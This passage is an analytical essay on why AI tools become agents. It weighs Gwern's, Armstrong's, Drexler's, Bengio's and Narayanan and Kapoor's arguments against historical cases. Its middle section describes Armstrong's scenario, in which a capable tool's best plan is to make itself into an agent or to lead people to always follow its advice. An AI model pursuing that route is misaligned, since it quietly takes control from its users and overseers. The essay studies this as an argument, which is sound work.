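Acting also exposes a system to situations that are missing from its data. Programs trained only on records of human Go games can respond badly to some very poor strategies, because the records don't include them. A large collection of random robot-arm movements would probably contain no successful grips, so a program could not learn to grip from it. AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves and became superhuman only by playing against itself.

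However, much of what Gwern calls action takes place inside the computer. His examples include attention, which lets a neural network focus on the relevant parts of its input, and programs that select training examples or design other networks. None of these requires authority over anything outside the computer. Translation programs use attention and are still tools. The laboratory above also gets its ten-test result if the program only recommends each temperature and a technician decides whether to try it. The argument is therefore a good reason to let systems make choices while they learn, but a much weaker reason to sell products that act.

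Language models are a mixed case. They acquired most of their general knowledge from text that people had already written, which is how tools learn in Gwern's account. Reinforcement learning then made them much better at long tasks. This sequence largely fits Gwern's earlier claim that reinforcement learning is "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch" but the least bad way to learn to control something complex.

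### Can an agent always match a tool?

Gwern also offers what he calls a "trivial proof" that agents can't be worse than tools. An agent can do everything a tool can, and it can also act. It does better than the tool when acting helps, and it can match the tool by declining to act when acting doesn't help.

This is true of the best available behaviour, since adding options can't make the best option worse, but a real system may not find that behaviour. Gwern explicitly assumes that the agent has enough data to learn where acting is unhelpful and looks far enough ahead for exploration to be worthwhile. Both assumptions can fail. In medicine, an agent could learn which actions are harmful by harming patients, but nobody would allow that. Language-model agents have also been bad at declining to act. In the planning test described earlier, they rarely recognized that a task was impossible.

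The proof leaves out the costs of errors, supervision and liability. In an invented example, a company gets 1,000 refund requests a month. A tool recommends a decision on each request, and a clerk spends $2 worth of time reviewing it. An agent that decides alone saves that $2,000. But suppose it makes ten errors that the clerk would have caught, at $150 each, and the company also pays $300 for monitoring and $400 for insurance. These costs total $2,200, which is more than the agent saves, so the company should keep the tool.

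Suppose the agent can identify the 100 hardest requests, which contain eight of the ten mistakes, and passes them to the clerk. It saves $1,800 on the rest, loses $300 on the two remaining mistakes and still costs $700 to monitor and insure, so the company comes out $800 ahead. But a smaller company with 100 requests and the same fixed costs would lose $550 a month. An agent that declined every request would save nothing, and its owner would still pay for monitoring and insurance as long as it was authorized to act.

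The proof now supports only the claim that permission to act is worth having if the system can identify the cases it is likely to get wrong, its mistakes cost little, and it makes enough decisions to cover the fixed costs. Many uses meet these conditions, and a company that starts with a tool may meet them later as the error rate falls or its business grows. Other uses may never meet them.

### When the tool recommends an agent

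The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong makes a different argument in *Tools want to become agents*. Suppose a very capable tool has to find the best plan to achieve a goal with its user's resources. Those resources include the tool itself, which may be better at the job than anything else the user has. For almost any goal, the best plan would then be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal.

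The new agent doesn't have to be an explicit part of the plan. It might be a side effect of a complicated plan, or the plan might involve copying the tool's software into another design. Armstrong also describes an indirect route, in which the plan leads people to consult the tool often and always follow its advice. The tool would then control the outcome without carrying out any action itself.

A commenter objected that a tool told to do a limited task and stop would not create an agent, since the agent wouldn't stop. Armstrong replied that "suggest a plan and stop" limits only the tool, and its plan can still contain an agent. Another objection was that the scenario is too vague to learn from. Armstrong answered that a toy situation in which the tool's top plan is to become an agent is easy to construct, but accepted that the real question is how far this generalizes.

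The argument applies only to a tool that can reason about its own abilities and search very widely for plans. A route planner considers only roads, so it can't recommend that someone connect it to the steering wheel. In all six cases of agentization, people had the idea, so none happened the way Armstrong describes. Another question from the same discussion fits the cases better: how would anyone stop people from making a tool slightly more of an agent at a time, when every step seems like a good idea? Human players of advanced chess gradually gave up their choices in this way.

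### Tools as the default

Karnofsky drew the opposite conclusion from the fact that programmers can separate calculating an action from carrying it out. In a passage that Gwern quotes, he wrote that a tool "ought to be our default picture" of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broadly human-level abilities. Such a tool would be extremely useful and, in his view, much safer than an agent.

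Gwern replies that people want results more than advice. Someone who asks for a route would rather get to the destination without driving. Gwern also disputes Karnofsky's main example, Google Maps, and suggests that it may be a "secret agent". This is because Google constantly tests versions of its products on users, learns from where they drive, and keeps what increases use and advertising revenue. The directions also change traffic, which produces new data.

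That conclusion depends on counting Google's engineers and managers as part of the system. The route planner by itself still returns a route and stops. But Gwern is right that a tool used by millions of people can have large effects, and that someone who looks only at the software would miss them.

Karnofsky was partly right about what came next, since ChatGPT was a tool when it appeared in 2022 and reached the public before any comparable agent. But he underestimated how soon developers would add an agent mode. If the step that executes an action is separate enough for one programmer to remove easily, another can easily restore it.

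### Many services instead of one agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposes a model called comprehensive AI services. People value AI for particular services, such as driving a car or proving a theorem, and no single service needs every ability. Developing new services is itself a service that AI can increasingly automate. A collection of such systems could therefore become as capable as any AGI, and keep improving, without anyone building a single agent that modifies itself and pursues broad goals. Drexler concludes that the practical incentives to build such an agent are surprisingly weak.

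Drexler still expects many services to be agents with stable, limited tasks, and agrees that the need for speed will favour direct AI control in missile guidance and financial trading. He expects people to keep the strategic decisions, because they are less urgent and have higher stakes. A system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options for a person to choose from.

Amdahl's law supports Drexler. If a board takes a week to choose a site for a factory that takes three years to build, removing the board would shorten the project by less than 1 percent. Drexler adds that oversight is partly how a designer finds out what people want, so removing it can make the product worse. For example, an architect who never consulted the client would finish sooner but might build the wrong house.

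Developments since 2019 partly fit Drexler's account. OpenAI's agents work for hours on research tasks while people set the priorities, which is close to his division between tactics and strategy. But he expected general ability to come from combining specialized systems, whereas the leading products are general models that write code, translate and operate a computer. He also concedes that the AI services he describes could be used to build AGI agents, and that so many people want to create AGI that somebody probably will unless others actively prevent it.

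### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues want to prevent tools from becoming agents. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a non-agentic system called Scientist AI. One part generates theories that could explain the available data, and another uses those theories to estimate the probability that an answer is true. Developers would train the system to explain what people say and do, whereas language models learn to imitate or please people.

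The proposal includes several measures to keep the system a tool. Its training objective would not depend on interactions with the real world. For forecasts that might influence events, such as election predictions, users could ask what would happen in a world where the system didn't exist, so it would gain nothing by making a self-fulfilling prediction.

Bengio and colleagues think that such a system could design experiments without being an agent, which directly answers Gwern's argument about learning. Suppose theories A and B are equally likely. In one experiment, the chance of a positive result is 90 percent if A is true and 10 percent if B is true. In another, the chances are 60 and 50 percent. A positive result would raise the probability of A to 90 percent in the first experiment, but only to about 55 percent in the second. The system needs only these probabilities to recommend the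 first experiment, and a person can decide whether to run it. Gwern would probably call choosing an experiment an action, so part of this disagreement is about words. The rest is about how much time a laboratory loses by asking a person, which is very little if each experiment takes weeks.

Bengio and colleagues also want to use Scientist AI as a guardrail. It would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action would cause harm, and block the action if that probability were too high. This use assumes that others will keep building agents.

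Bengio and his colleagues admit that Scientist AI would be easy to convert into an agent. Someone could ask it how to achieve a goal, carry out the answer, report what happened and ask again, which is the same loop that turned GPT-4 into Auto-GPT. They also write that competition between companies and between countries selects for more autonomous AI, and that global coordination is the only solution. So they largely agree with Gwern about the pressure to build agents, but disagree about whether people should give in to it. Scientist AI was a research plan when they described it, and the historical cases can't show whether it would perform as well as an agent.

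### Institutions as a brake

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the main argument that control will pass to machines slowly even without such coordination. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and getting people and organizations to use those products. Factories took decades to benefit from electricity because owners first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked.

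They expect change to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. They had examined about 50 systems that predict people's behaviour in areas such as criminal justice and insurance, and most used decades-old statistical techniques. A more complex tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it partly relied on doctors who had spotted the sepsis themselves.

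Narayanan and Kapoor also answer the argument that agents learn better. AlphaZero learned board games by itself in hours, but self-driving cars took more than two decades, because every round of learning had to be safe enough for a public road. Acting may be the best way to learn, but it is fast only where mistakes do little harm. Waymo, which they describe as cautious, pulled ahead of Cruise and Uber, which hurried. Cruise lost its licence, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

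They agree with Gwern that a person who has to approve every action either becomes a rubber stamp or loses to a less safe competitor. They favor other kinds of control, such as audits, automatic shutdowns and strict limits on what a system can access. Their argument therefore predicts agents with restricted authority, not that tools will stay tools. They also leave out military AI, which is a large omission here because military demand produced both TacAir-Soar and the drones Gwern uses as an example.

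Some evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports them. Prospect reported in June 2025 that the Mayo Clinic used more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and employed 55 percent more radiologists than in 2016, when Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training them. Tian's *A Data-Driven Explanation* reports from Stanford's 2026 AI Index that fewer than 10 percent of organizations were deploying agents in almost every business function, and describes coding as the exception. These deployment figures predate the models released in autumn 2026, so they may already be too low.

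Reliability may explain part of the gap. An agent that succeeds nine times out of ten might always fail at one kind of task, or it might fail at random. If it always fails at one kind of task, a business can give that task to a person, but if it fails at random, the business has to check everything. Narayanan and Kapoor are among the co-authors of a paper that proposes measuring reliability separately from accuracy, according to the Berkman Klein Center (2026). Forkast quoted Bryan Silverthorn, who directs work on autonomy at Amazon, asking whether agents are "reliable enough to trust with real business processes". His concern is more credible because Amazon sells agents.

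Critics reply that institutions will fail to hold agents back. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will begin to improve itself within two to ten years, and become capable enough to make present limits irrelevant. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that impacts that start gradually may not stay gradual. Institutions could still refuse to give a very capable system authority, but they would give up more by refusing. AI companies also need little permission to use agents in their own research, so the institutions that slow adoption in hospitals would do little to slow self-improvement there.

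*Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* raises a problem closer to Armstrong's. It cites an interview in which Narayanan seems to describe chief executives handing most of their big decisions to AI advisers. If an executive nearly always accepts the advice, the company has given up much of its control even though the AI is only a tool.

### Checking the predictions

Each argument makes some prediction about where agents should appear.

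| Argument | Where agents should appear | Where tools should remain | Cases that fit | Cases that fit badly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People cause delay (Gwern) | Many quick decisions with cheap mistakes | Slow work that a person can check quickly | Spam filters, coding agents, simulated pilots | Shakey, which was slower than a person |
| Agents learn better (Gwern) | Tasks that allow cheap trial and error | Tasks with plenty of good data | AlphaGo, AlphaFold | Auto-GPT, whose model did not learn from its actions |
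| The best plan is an agent (Armstrong) | Wherever tools can plan with themselves as a resource | Tools that search only a narrow set of options | Route planners | None so far |
| Limited services (Drexler) | Urgent tasks with clear limits | Strategic decisions | Simulated pilots, research agents under human direction | General models that do many jobs |
| Institutions (Narayanan and Kapoor) | Low-stakes work first | Dangerous or regulated work | MYCIN, OASIS, prescriptions in Utah | Social media feeds, which spread with little regulation |

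The arguments about delay and institutions fit the most cases, and they are compatible. Both imply that agents will arrive early in programming, where a computer can test the work and undo mistakes, and late in medicine. They differ on how long the obstacles will last. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but thinks "the pressure will always be there". Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea that technology determines what society does with it. The cases can't settle this, because a system that is still a tool after 50 years might yet become an agent.

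Demand alone is a poor explanation for when computer-use agents arrived, because people wanted agents long before they could build useful ones. OpenAI provides something close to a controlled comparison, since it had money and the same goal in both 2016 and 2025 but had language models only in 2025. Capability therefore best explains the timing.

Capability alone doesn't fully explain why tools become agents, though. MYCIN gave advice as good as a specialist's, but hospitals didn't use it. Funding explains more of the early history, including the start and end of the Shakey project. Soar's move into simulated aircraft required a working problem solver, a shortage of pilots and DARPA's money.

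The recent wave of agents also has strong commercial backing. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AI companies build agents because users want them and investors are excited about them. Its evidence is mostly 2025 announcements by OpenAI, Microsoft, xAI and Google, which show what the companies hoped to sell. In January 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that agents might "join the workforce" that year. The low deployment figures a year later suggest that investors were more enthusiastic about agents than most customers were.

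### Adding agents and removing tools

Gwern concludes that somebody will build agents from any useful technique, and that agents will then displace tools because people who use agents will outcompete those who don't. The evidence for the first claim is much better. One interested developer is enough to build an agent, whereas a tool disappears only if nearly all its users give it up.

Agents do sometimes displace tools. YouTube once used a system that predicted which video a viewer would watch next. Its replacement was trained by reinforcement learning to account for the later effects of its recommendations. According to Gwern, the project's lead researcher called this YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years. At Anthropic, coding agents have largely replaced chatbots that only suggested code. In both cases, the old tool's output was useful only as a step towards something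 the new system could do itself.

Tools last longer when their output has several uses. Chess players still study with engines that could easily beat them, because they want to understand the game. Biologists use AlphaFold's structures for purposes its developers could not have listed in advance. Agents also use tools heavily. Coding agents constantly run search programs and automatic tests, and the Virtual Lab's agents relied on AlphaFold. More agents can therefore mean more tool use, though with fewer people reading the results.
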